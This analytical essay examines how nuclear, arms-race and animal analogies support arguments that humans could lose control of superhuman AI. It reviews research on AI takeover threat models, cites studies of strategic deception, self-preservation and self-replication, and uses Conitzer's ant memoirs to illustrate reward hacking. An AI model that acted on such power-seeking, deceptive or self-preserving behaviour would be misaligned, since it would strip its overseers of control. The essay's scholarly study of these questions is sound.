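# Comparing superhuman AI to nuclear weapons, arms races and humans among ants

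## What the comparisons are used to prove and how to test them

People who warn that humans could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often liken AI to the atomic bomb, the competition to build it to the Cold War arms race, and the position of humans beside a far more capable machine to that of ants beside humans. The best-known comparison is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories hold that the world should treat the danger of AI wiping out humanity as "a global priority", alongside dangers on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, made the nuclear parallel explicit in its *AI Extinction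 Statement Press Release* (2023), where he called for "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb".

The sentence contains no argument for the risk itself. That argument has several steps, and the comparisons to nuclear weapons, arms races and humans among ants are relevant to different steps.

### The argument in five premises

Superhuman AI is AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, including planning, research and persuasion. A capability gap is the difference in ability between a system and those who are supposed to control it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system whose actions matter to them.

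Official definitions of loss of control are similar to this one. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that there must be no clear path to regaining control, so a system that misbehaves and goes offline the next day would not count. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that most of this literature never defines control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose some control to systems far below the superhuman level, merely because the systems disrupt something people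 depend on.

The argument for expecting a loss of control to superhuman AI goes roughly like this:

1. Developers will build AI systems far more capable than people.
2. A large capability gap gives the more capable party the power to decide what happens to the other.
3. The aims of such systems will not include human welfare unless someone succeeds in putting it there.
4. Developers will go on building even if they believe premises 1 to 3.
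5. People could not catch and undo a serious failure.

Under the first three premises, something other than humanity decides humanity's future and has no built-in reason to care about it. The last two rule out ways this danger might still be avoided. Under premise 4, companies don't stop once they see the danger, and under premise 5, a first bad accident doesn't teach everyone a lesson in time.

Because the conclusion needs all five premises, support for one of them may do little to raise its probability. Suppose a reader gives each premise a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones are true (the numbers are invented for illustration). The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If the ant comparison persuades the reader to raise premise 2 to 0.95, that chance rises to about 0.39. This calculation covers only one route to disaster. If Chin and colleagues are right that people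 can lose control without any machine gaining it, a low result would not mean that human control is safe.

The table shows which premise each comparison bears on.

| Comparison | Premise | What the comparison is supposed to make believable |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and ants | 2 and 3 | The more capable party decides, and can do great harm without ill will |
| Nuclear chain reaction | 1 | Progress can feed on itself once AI systems do the research that improves AI systems |
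| First atomic test | 5 | Some experiments allow no second attempt |
| Custody of weapons | 5 | Safeguards on a very dangerous thing have to work every time |
| Arms race | 4 | Rivals build what they fear because they fear falling behind more |
| Deterrence and non-proliferation | Whether 4 can be overcome | States have sometimes held back from using or spreading a weapon |

None of the premises depends on a comparison alone, and one can defend or attack each without mentioning ants or nuclear weapons. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a longer version of what he calls the "core argument", and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his steps. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion, and that understand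 what gaining power would do for them. The second is that it will be harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do. The third is that some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers humanity.

Philosophers have criticised the usual defence of premise 3, which is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system will want power whatever its other goals are. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that getting from this idea to catastrophe requires two further significant premises: that developers cannot reliably remove the tendency before release, and that a superhuman agent which values power would endanger everyone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more critical. It argues that the classic argument requires a wide range of intelligent agents to pursue their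 goals to a catastrophic degree, and that the arguments for this claim meet "significant obstacles". One leading theorem, for instance, defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and a system could seek power in that sense out of a selfless wish to benefit humanity. If these criticisms hold up, anyone defending premise 3 has to rely more on comparisons such as the one with ants, which makes it more important to know how much support a comparison can provide.

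### How an argument by analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an argument from analogy. The arguer compares a source case, which people know well, with a target case, which they want to know about. The two share some known features, and the arguer infers that the target case also has a further feature of the source case. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, take their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was not unreasonable to think they might have inhabitants.

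In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed writing such arguments in two columns, with the source case on the left and the target case on the right. Each row shows a likeness (the Earth has a moon, Mars has moons) or a difference. Each column shows how the features of a single case are related, for example whether sunlight has anything to do with life on Earth. Hesse thought the argument depended on the columns. The features that the two cases share must be causally related to the inferred feature in the source case, and no essential part of that causal relation may be known to fail in the target. Physicists once made good use of an analogy between heat and a flowing fluid. On Hesse's view, they had to give it up when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved, because conservation was central to the fluid theory.

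Her conditions were a little too strict. Mathematicians often argue by analogy even though they have no causes to appeal to, and whether a difference is "essential" depends on what one is trying to infer. Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows for both points and is more useful for AI. It has two conditions. First, the source case must have a clear connection, whether causal, logical or of some other stated kind, between the known similarities and the inferred one. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case, which means that no known difference blocks it.

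The strength of an argument from comparison doesn't depend on the number of similarities, and a closer similarity sometimes makes the argument weaker. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But ancient Mars is more likely to have had life, because the Antarctic microbes survive despite the cold.

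The same problem comes up when people list what AI and nuclear weapons have in common. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) charts ten features that the two share and ten that belong to AI alone. The shared features include having peaceful as well as military uses, a part in great-power rivalry and the potential for catastrophe. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is general-purpose, comes mostly from private companies, keeps getting cheaper and has not yet caused mass deaths. Klyman and Piliero conclude that the differences matter more, and they are probably right about their own question, which is how governments should regulate AI. But who pays for the research hardly matters to premise 2, which is about whether a large gap in ability brings power with it. And an argument that is trying to establish that AI poses catastrophic risks cannot use "poses catastrophic risks" as a known similarity.

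John Norton, another philosopher of science, holds that no universal rule separates good analogies from bad ones and that the quality of each depends on particular facts about the two cases. In practice, he and Bartha disagree less than this suggests, because Bartha's conditions don't produce a score. To apply them, an advocate has to state the connection, a critic has to point to the difference that breaks it, and both then have to check the facts.

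### The 2023 statement under the test

Read strictly, the statement is barely an argument by analogy, because the two dangers it places beside AI, pandemics and nuclear war, share little except the scale of the possible harm. A virus spreads without anyone deciding that it should, while a missile needs a launch order. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes the same restriction explicit, comparing AI with nuclear technology "in terms of consequences rather than physics". The known likeness would therefore be harm to whole societies, and the inferred likeness would be that AI also deserves the world's attention.

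The comparison meets Bartha's first condition. People give nuclear war priority because of how many it could kill, and the same reason would apply to AI if it had a chance of killing as many that was not negligible. The weak point is the supposedly known likeness, because whether AI could cause harm on that scale is in dispute. The statement presupposes the risk and ranks it, so it is more testimony than argument. The Center for AI Safety presents it in much that way, saying that it aims to open up discussion and to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts take the most severe risks seriously.

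Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack replied in 2024 with *Today's AI Threat*, published by Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation. They argue that recent attempts to equate AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack rest on "a misleadingly simple analogy" from the early Cold War. They think a better model is nuclear winter, the prolonged cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun, which could make harvests fail far from any target. AI harm would then be a cascade of disruptions through connected systems, with no single moment of attack. They begin with disruptions that are already happening: disinformation that sows distrust, social media algorithms that increase polarization, and mass-produced synthetic media that weaken democratic participation.

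This is a weak objection to the statement's ranking. The reason for giving nuclear war priority does not depend on speed, and a nuclear winter would be no less catastrophic because it was slow. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University known for his research on nuclear winter, signed the statement. Its organisers also acknowledged present harms. In the press release, Hendrycks named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and asked people to confront the danger from future systems as well.

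The reply is a stronger objection to arguments that need a sudden event, above all to premise 5. If control slips away over years, people have many chances to notice and change course, and there is no single irreversible moment. Some research on loss of control has also moved in this direction. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) contrasts the older view, that a capable system either remains under human control or does not, with accounts in which loss of control builds up "through drift, dependency, and the displacement of human participation". This is only partly reassuring, because people who have come to depend on a system may find at each step that switching it off would be worse for them than leaving it on.

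The comparison to nuclear winter is also an analogy and has to meet the same conditions. In a nuclear winter, the connection between local fires and distant famine is physical, because smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail. For AI, distrust and polarization would have to lead to harm on a comparable scale, and that connection is much less well understood. The comparison makes it reasonable to look for cascades, but it does not show whether they would lead to extinction.

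### What researchers take from the nuclear case

Scholars who write about AI policy still use the nuclear comparison despite such objections, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) examines what they use it for. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, ran keyword searches in two large citation databases, a preprint archive and the open web for articles, preprints and policy reports in English. She kept those that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, then searched their reference lists for more. She ended up with 43 works after excluding those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, made no recommendations for AI, or were about extending existing treaties to particular military uses of AI.

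The works that ask the largest questions study the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control after the war. A second group studies international security and strategy, including races and deterrence. A third studies international institutions and agreements. A fourth, mostly recent, looks to nuclear power for lessons about domestic safety regulation, including how companies should manage risk, how regulators should inspect them, and who pays after an accident. "The nuclear analogy" therefore covers many comparisons, and an objection that defeats one may not affect the others. For example, scholars largely agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon, but this does not weaken the work on liability law.

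Hatz's main finding is that the comparison does useful work even where the likeness is poor. She describes three such uses.

One use of these comparisons is to supply shared concepts. Nuclear strategists spent decades working out what deterrence and stability mean, and writers on AI can borrow their vocabulary, even to describe how AI differs from nuclear weapons. For example, the position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) grants that no historical analogy captures AI perfectly but still uses nuclear arms control as one, in part because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence.

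The comparisons are also used to warn about what fails. Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, one of the works in the review, describes how Soviet spies got through the project's security. Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work because they believe secrecy will keep them well ahead of their rivals at the end. The nuclear record can also widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. In the 1940s serious officials proposed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body, and knowing this makes it a little harder to dismiss an equally drastic idea for AI as unthinkable.

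Hatz is right that none of this requires AI to resemble a bomb in general, but her second use needs more likeness than the other two. Ord's warning applies to AI only if AI secrets leak for similar reasons and at a similar rate, which is the kind of causal claim Bartha asks for. When scholars conclude that a nuclear policy would fail for AI because the two technologies differ, most of their evidence comes from what they know about AI, and they use the history mainly to raise the question. Using the concept of deterrence for both technologies is no evidence that rival AI powers will deter one another.

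Hatz's choice of works also affects what the review can show. She included only authors who drew on the nuclear case in depth and derived recommendations from it, so they had all found it worth using. Many of them criticize particular borrowings from it, but someone who dismissed the comparison as useless in two pages would not be among the 43.

Historians in Hatz's sample also caution that nuclear weapons arrived only once. Nobody can rerun the 1940s with a different American president or less spying to see what would have changed, and the surviving record may be biased. With a single case, it is hard to tell which features caused the outcome and which were incidental, and Bartha's first condition depends on that distinction. Hatz also suggests that the best nuclear parallel may change faster than researchers can study it. Early papers drew comparisons with the anxious physicists of 1939,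 while more recent ones tend to use treaties and inspection regimes.

### Possible, likely, workable

How good an analogy has to be depends on what one concludes from it. Susan Stebbing, a British logician, found Reid's argument about life on other planets "suggestive" because his conclusion was so modest. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the same argument because people knew so little about the planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of "plausible" in such cases. It can mean that an idea deserves investigation or that it has some particular degree of probability. People arguing about AI easily move from the first meaning to the second, and often go on to recommend a policy.

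The most modest conclusion a comparison can support is that something is possible. One good example can be enough to show this, if it has the right connection to AI. Stephen Hawking's example of an anthill flooded by people who want a dam and have nothing against ants counters the claim that only a hostile machine could be dangerous, but it doesn't show how often indifference leads to that kind of harm.

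Concluding that loss of control is likely requires evidence about AI systems themselves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and self-replication. It assesses whether each experiment measured what it was supposed to measure, covered the whole property, and would give the same result outside the laboratory. Its overall verdict is "weakly plausible", and it stresses that this grades the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Deception had the broadest support. The two available studies of self-replication had conflicting results, and the evidence weighed slightly against situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. No study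 did well on whether its findings would generalize to real use.

The systems in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict does not cover newer ones. According to the Singapore Consensus, from August 2026, evidence for capabilities that could undermine human control is growing, but current systems still cannot bring about a full loss of control. Uuk and colleagues warn that for the most dangerous properties, a realistic experiment may be impossible to run responsibly. That helps explain why people turn to comparisons, but a comparison cannot replace a measurement, and learning more about anthills would not change any of these ratings.

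The conclusion that a policy which worked before would work again demands the most of a comparison, because the two cases must be alike both in the danger and in whatever made the policy succeed. In the press release, Hendrycks pointed out that the world has cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and called for the same level of effort on AI. Others have proposed an atomic-energy agency for AI. This is reasonable as a call for effort, but predicting that cooperation will follow requires explaining why governments cooperated the first time. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and several of the scholars in Hatz's review likewise contrast the agreement about the danger after 1945 with the present lack of agreement about AI. If the bombings were a large part of the cause, the comparison implies that governments will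 cooperate on AI only after an AI disaster, which according to premise 5 would be too late.

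## The ant comparison: what a large gap in ability is said to imply

### Hawking's anthill

In October 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions from Reddit users, including a teacher of AI who told students that fears of an evil machine were overblown, because software has no motives and only optimizes a function that people wrote. The teacher thought the real danger was that complicated code behaves unpredictably in unusual cases, and asked whether Hawking's view was compatible with this. In his reply, which *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints, Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented him and wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He asked the teacher to imagine running a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. The person in charge doesn't need to hate ants, but it is "too bad for the ants", and Hawking did not want humanity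 to end up in their position. He repeated the passage almost word for word in his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), which the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* quotes.

Written out as an argument, the story has five steps:

1. The builders want something that has nothing to do with ants, in this case clean electricity.
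2. They are good at getting what they want.
3. Getting it means flooding the ground where the ants live.
4. The ants cannot prevent the flood.
5. The builders don't care enough about the ants to change the plan.

The ants drown, although nobody wished them any harm.

Step 4 corresponds to premise 2, about the power that a capability gap brings, and step 5 to premise 3, about the aims of superhuman AI. The ants' fate depends as much on step 5 as on step 4, but people who retell the story tend to dwell on power. Robert Hart, in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, takes it to mean that computers might someday have "life-and-death power over us", as people now have over less intelligent beings. To see why step 5 matters, suppose the law required the builders to move every anthill before filling the reservoir. The gap in ability would be just as large, but it would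 now save the ants, who could never have worked out for themselves that the valley was about to flood.

Readers also have different grounds for accepting the two steps. Everyone knows that ants have never stopped a dam. For step 5, Hawking relies on readers knowing that they rarely think about ants, but the story gives no reason to think machines would be as indifferent to people. Hawking wrote that people are in trouble *if* the goals of a very capable AI differ from theirs, but in the story he assumes the indifference.

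He did give a reason for it elsewhere in the same session. A biologist objected that species compete for resources because natural selection has shaped them to reproduce, and that a machine might have no such interest. Hawking agreed that a designed system could in principle have any goals. But he cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's view that an extremely intelligent system would probably try to survive and gather resources whatever its goal, because both would help it achieve that goal, and that people could lose their resources as a result. This is the usual defence of premise 3, which philosophers have criticized for the reasons given earlier.

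Hawking's conclusion also depends on Omohundro's argument at step 3. The dam destroys one anthill because both are in the same valley, and ants elsewhere are unaffected. To conclude that all of humanity is in danger, we need a reason to expect a machine's projects to conflict with human life nearly everywhere. We would have one if more resources help with almost any goal.

In a newer version of the story, the ant is killed on purpose. Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026), published by an animal-rights group, describes a television interview with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares described AI systems that use up what people need to live, with the excuse that "it's nothing personal". One of the presenters replied that when she finds an ant in her kitchen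 she puts down poison, without hating the ant. Hawking's ants die as a side effect of the dam, but the presenter kills hers because it is in her way. If people suffer only from the side effects of an AI's project, they may be safe once the project ends or moves elsewhere. If they are an obstacle, for example because they could switch the AI off, it has a reason to act against them wherever they are.

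### Gorillas, chickens and a tiger

Other writers use other animals, and the choice affects what the comparison can support. Ants are useful for illustrating that great harm can happen without ill will, and that the weaker party may have no idea what is happening to it, since an ant cannot conceive of a dam. Hawking made a similar point with snails in the Reddit session, where he imagined machines whose intelligence exceeds ours "by more than ours exceeds that of snails". Ants are less useful for illustrating a weaker party that sees the danger coming and can argue about what to do, as people can now.

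Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses gorillas rather than ants for the comparison. In Edoardo Campanella's (2024) summary of what Russell and others call the gorilla problem, the ancestors of today's gorillas also produced, by an accident of evolution about ten million years ago, the line that led to humans. The two species still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. Whether gorillas survive now depends largely on what people decide about forests and hunting. According to a review of *Human Compatible* (2019) in The Next Web, Russell asks whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines.

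Gorillas illustrate premise 2 alone better than ants do. Many people care about gorillas and pay to protect them, so the problem isn't simply indifference, but gorillas have no say in whether the protection continues. The example could still be relevant to someone who expects developers to succeed in making superhuman AI kind, because the AI would decide whether to remain kind.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, makes the same argument without the ants. Human intelligence gives people power over other species, and people are going to build systems with superhuman intelligence, so they will have to retain power "forever, over entities that are far more powerful than ourselves". He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. In the tradition he describes, a machine is more intelligent the more likely its actions are to achieve its objectives.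 With these definitions, premise 2 is almost true by definition when people and the machine want incompatible things. It remains uncertain whether a system that is better than people at research, planning and persuasion would also be better at getting its way in a world where people own the buildings and control the electricity. The history of humans and gorillas is some evidence that it would, but it is a single case, and a lot besides intelligence changed over those ten million years.

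Russell's argument for premise 3 differs from Hawking's. Russell expects harm from the fixed objectives people give machines, because people cannot state what they want completely and correctly. He compares this to the stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two. The gorilla comparison has no counterpart to this part of his argument, since gorillas did not give humans their objectives.

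In May 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, that anyone who wants to know what it's like not to be the "apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken" (*The good, the bad, and the apocalypse*, 2025). He repeated the line in June on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). His stated point there is helplessness, because just before the line he says that people could not prevent a smarter system from getting rid of them if it wanted to, so researchers should work on making sure it never wants to.

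But people also breed chickens, confine them and eat them, so the example suggests that a stronger party might have a use for a weaker one. Rise for Animals draws that conclusion openly, and suggests that machines farming humans might be more frightening than extinction. This would require machines to need something from people that they could not get more easily another way. Hinton seems to expect the opposite, since he told RNZ that "we'd no longer be needed". If he is right, the chicken example illustrates powerlessness well but does little to help predict what would happen next.

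On the podcast Hinton also described the one case he knows of in which the less intelligent party is in control, a baby and its mother. The baby has control because mothers evolved to find its crying unbearable. When the interviewer remarked that not all mothers are like this, Hinton agreed and said that then the baby is not in control and "bad things happen". So the case isn't really an exception to premise 2, because the mother could always walk away. The baby is protected because her aims include its welfare, and Hinton thinks developers need to find a way to achieve the same with AI.

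In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) describes being bitten on the finger by his pet rabbit. He treated the bite with ointment and a band-aid, but writes that he would be dead if the rabbit had been a tiger. People mostly keep pets that are smaller and weaker than they are, which lets them train the animals and hold them down if necessary. Smith thinks humans have been safe in a similar way because nothing on Earth was more intelligent than they were. He thinks this is ending or has already ended, and that from now on "we'll all be sleeping next to a tiger".

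Smith's rabbit is gentle but bit him by accident, and he came to little harm because the rabbit is small. The same mistake by a much stronger animal could have killed him. The owner of a rabbit can learn from the first bite, which is also relevant to premise 5. Hinton had used a similar image in a television interview in April 2025, when he said that the owner of a tiger cub should worry unless they can be very sure that it won't want to kill them when it grows up (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). He called this the best way to understand the situation "emotionally".

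The tiger, though, is an odd choice as evidence about intelligence. Tigers are dangerous because they are strong, and Hinton introduced the tiger cub comparison on the podcast by telling the interviewer to forget about intelligence and think about physical strength. People are much weaker than tigers, yet they keep them in zoos. This supports premise 2, since the more intelligent party decides what happens, but people are the more intelligent party in that comparison.

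### Butler and Turing

The idea is older than computers. The English writer Samuel Butler arrived in New Zealand in 1859 and, as the artificial-life researchers Taylor and Dorin recount, soon read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius". Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than plants and animals had, with usefulness to humans taking the place of natural selection. He wrote that humans would eventually be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

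He thought this might be quite comfortable, because people "on the whole" treat the animals they depend on kindly, and machines would depend on people for fuel, repairs and the building of new machines. He also saw that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without help. Still, he called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were already slaves. The letter is partly a joke (there is a passage about courtship between steam engines), but the point about kindness is serious. It is an early form of an objection that economists now make, that the strong have a reason to look after anyone they can profitably trade with. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler included a warning that people would come to rank no higher beside machines than "the beasts of the field" do beside people, along with a complaint that many seem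 ready to accept this future because they would probably be better off.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, discussed the same possibility in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for BBC radio in which he referred to *Erewhon*. He thought that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In another BBC talk that year, he compared this to being overtaken by pigs or rats, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. He thought that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, humans as a species should feel "greatly humbled".

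Scholars disagree about how far Turing was joking. Either way, he predicted only who would be in control. Unlike Butler, he gave no reason to expect the machines to treat people well or badly.

### Conitzer's ants, who get what they ask for

The danger in all these comparisons is that the more capable party might not want what is good for the weaker one. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer assumes this problem has been solved. He asks what ants would have requested, and how it would have turned out, if they had been able to align humans with their interests, so that humans did what the ants wanted, as the ants understood it.

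Conitzer wants to discuss options that humans could never think of, but no human can give an example of one. He uses ants because humans can think of many things that would never occur to an ant. He writes seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants under different rules, leaving aside whether it is technically possible to align humans in this way and whether it would be fair to them.

The simplest rule the ants could give the humans is a list of jobs. The humans would then build bridges for the colony and throw spears at anteaters, but they would have no science, because the ants didn't know to ask for it. If a disease started killing the ants, the humans would carry on with their work and not be especially troubled.

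In three other memoirs the humans are free to study. They learn about infectious disease, but a fungus destroys many colonies anyway because of limits on what the humans may do:

- Under one set of rules they understand the fungus, but their duties are still bridges and predators. This could happen if the ants had trained them by demonstration, or had banned any action based on a theory that ants cannot follow.
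- Under another they may only pass on information, like an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, but explaining infection proves impossible.
- In the third memoir they may act on what they know, as long as the ants can recognize the action. They steer infected ants away from the colony, but an antifungal is out of the question.

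Looser rules cause different problems. In one memoir, the humans find it deeply satisfying to kill anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on farms that cover a significant fraction of the land, release them next to the ants and spear them. Some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants first. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Their standard example is a machine built to make paperclips that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Conitzer points out that people can foresee that outcome, whereas the ants could not have foreseen anteater farms and could not understand them even afterwards.

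The ants do better when they declare the anthill sacred and leave everything else to the humans. The humans build laboratories on Mars, use other planets to defend the ants and look for ways to keep the Earth safe as the sun changes. The ants stay in their unaltered hills and don't know what a planet is. They might have liked to spread to other planets, even if that meant living in slightly different hills, but the rule doesn't allow it.

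In the last memoir, the humans try to do whatever the ants would want if the ants understood as much as humans do. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides, with some controversy, that ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Time would pass more slowly for the travellers, so they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about whether ants would want this, because an ant that could understand the question would be a different kind of creature. The Council could instead try to maximize the ants' pleasure and minimize their pain, but then it would be acting mainly on its own view of what is good for them.

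Conitzer's argument differs from Hawking's, in which the ants drown because the builders don't care about them. Conitzer's humans do as they are told, and things still go wrong. Premise 3 allows that someone might succeed in giving superhuman AI aims that include human welfare, and Conitzer asks what success would consist of. A common reply to Hawking is that people, unlike ants, will have designed the more capable party. That reply doesn't work against Conitzer, because in his version the ants designed the humans.

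In return, Conitzer has to assume that some important options are permanently beyond human understanding. He considers that AI may not get that far ahead, or that language and culture may let people keep up with a lot of effort and some help from AI. He finds the second idea fairly plausible but doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it, noting that quantum physics is still unintuitive after a century. That example is not very convincing, because physicists can state quantum theory exactly, use it to make predictions and teach it to students, while ants can do nothing comparable with the theory of infection.

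People also know that there are things they don't understand, and they can ask for a result without knowing how to achieve it. A patient can ask for a cure without knowing how the drug works. So the memoirs about the fungus may not apply well to humans, who would ask for the antifungal in some way, even if only by asking for a cure. The anteater farms and the Council are more worrying. When a patient trusts a drug, other people have understood and tested it, but if Conitzer's assumption is right, nobody could check a superhuman system's plans like this. And the more open-ended the request, the more the system has to decide for itself what people would have wanted.

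Conitzer doesn't conclude that alignment research is useless. He suspects many researchers have more modest systems in mind, such as AI that is vastly better than people at engineering but worse at other things, or AI that imitates people very effectively without understanding much. These systems could also be deadly, but he thinks the methods researchers can test today are more likely to work on them than on AI that surpasses people as far as people surpass ants. With that kind of AI, he thinks researchers will have to deal with some of the hardest problems in philosophy, such as whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superhuman system might discover them and need less guidance from people, although Conitzer adds that the right thing could turn out to be letting humanity die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

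### A possible outcome with no probability and no date

Hawking's argument, if every step is granted, shows that a very capable AI system could destroy people without any ill will towards them, but not how likely this is or when it might happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his influential book *Superintelligence* (2014) that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close or on anyone being able to predict its date. Defending the book in Undark, Hart replies to Bostrom's critics that, given the stakes, people need to think in advance about a runaway increase in machine intelligence as long as one is possible. That is a fair argument for doing some research, but how much people should give up to avoid the danger depends on how likely it is.

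The anthill story is equally consistent with any chance of an AI takeover between 1% and 99%, and people who give probabilities and dates don't get them from animal comparisons. Smith expects AI to overtake humans within a couple of years, based on AI systems' results in mathematics and the growing length of the software tasks they can complete. In 2015 Hawking advised his questioners not to trust anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetimes. Nolan reports that Hinton puts the chance that AI will take over at 10 to 20% and calls this a "wild guess". In the same interview, Hinton said that the chance is very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, and that nearly all the experts could agree on that.

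## Objections to the ant comparison and the replies

### Intelligence is not a single scale

The claim that AI could be as far above people as people are above ants depends on a single scale of intelligence that includes all three. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that no such scale exists. He thinks intelligence consists of many separate abilities, and that nobody could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but people are far better at most other things. Kelly expects AI systems to be uneven in the same way, as physical machines are. After 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outrun and outlift any human, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

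This objection attacks premise 1, because if "smarter than humans" means nothing, nobody can build something much smarter than humans. But premise 1 doesn't require a single scale. Suppose a person scores 5 out of 10 on each of planning, research and persuasion, and an AI system scores 9, 8 and 9. The AI system is more capable however we weight the three abilities. The weights would matter only if the person scored higher on one of them, for example if the AI system scored 2 on persuasion. Even then, premise 2 depends on the abilities that settle a conflict. Squirrels remember acorns better than people do, but that doesn't help them stop people from cutting down a forest.

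Kelly also argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. That may be true, but people are generalists too. Some animal or machine beats them at almost every physical task, yet people still decide what happens to animals and machines. A general AI system could also use a specialized program whenever it needed one, as people use calculators.

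The AI systems of 2026 fit part of Kelly's description. Their abilities are still uneven, but a single model can now write software, translate and solve hard mathematical problems, often better than the specialized programs that came before it. In 2017 Kelly could find no evidence that AI's output was growing exponentially, rather than just its inputs, and the experts he asked told him they had no measure of intelligence. Researchers now have at least one measure of output. Smith cites the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete, which has risen steeply. This measure covers only one kind of work, so it isn't the general scale that Kelly says doesn't exist. Still, his essay was a poor guide to how AI would develop over the next nine years.

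His point about time has held up better. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. If he is right, a large gap in ability would take time to become a large gap in power, because a superhuman system would also have to run experiments and build things. People might notice during that time, which matters for premise 5. His argument offers little reassurance about a system that gets what it wants by persuading people or breaking into computers, since neither requires new physics.

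The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she describes asking Yoshua Bengio at a conference how a system without empathy or conscious self-reflection becomes superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She thinks such talk makes people forget what they value about being human. That may be a good reason to choose another word, but premise 1 is only about ability at intellectual work, and a system could have that ability without feeling anything. Vallor also agrees with Bengio that putting powerful and unpredictable AI systems in charge of critical infrastructure is dangerous. If she is right that these systems lack empathy, that is a reason to take premise 3 more seriously.

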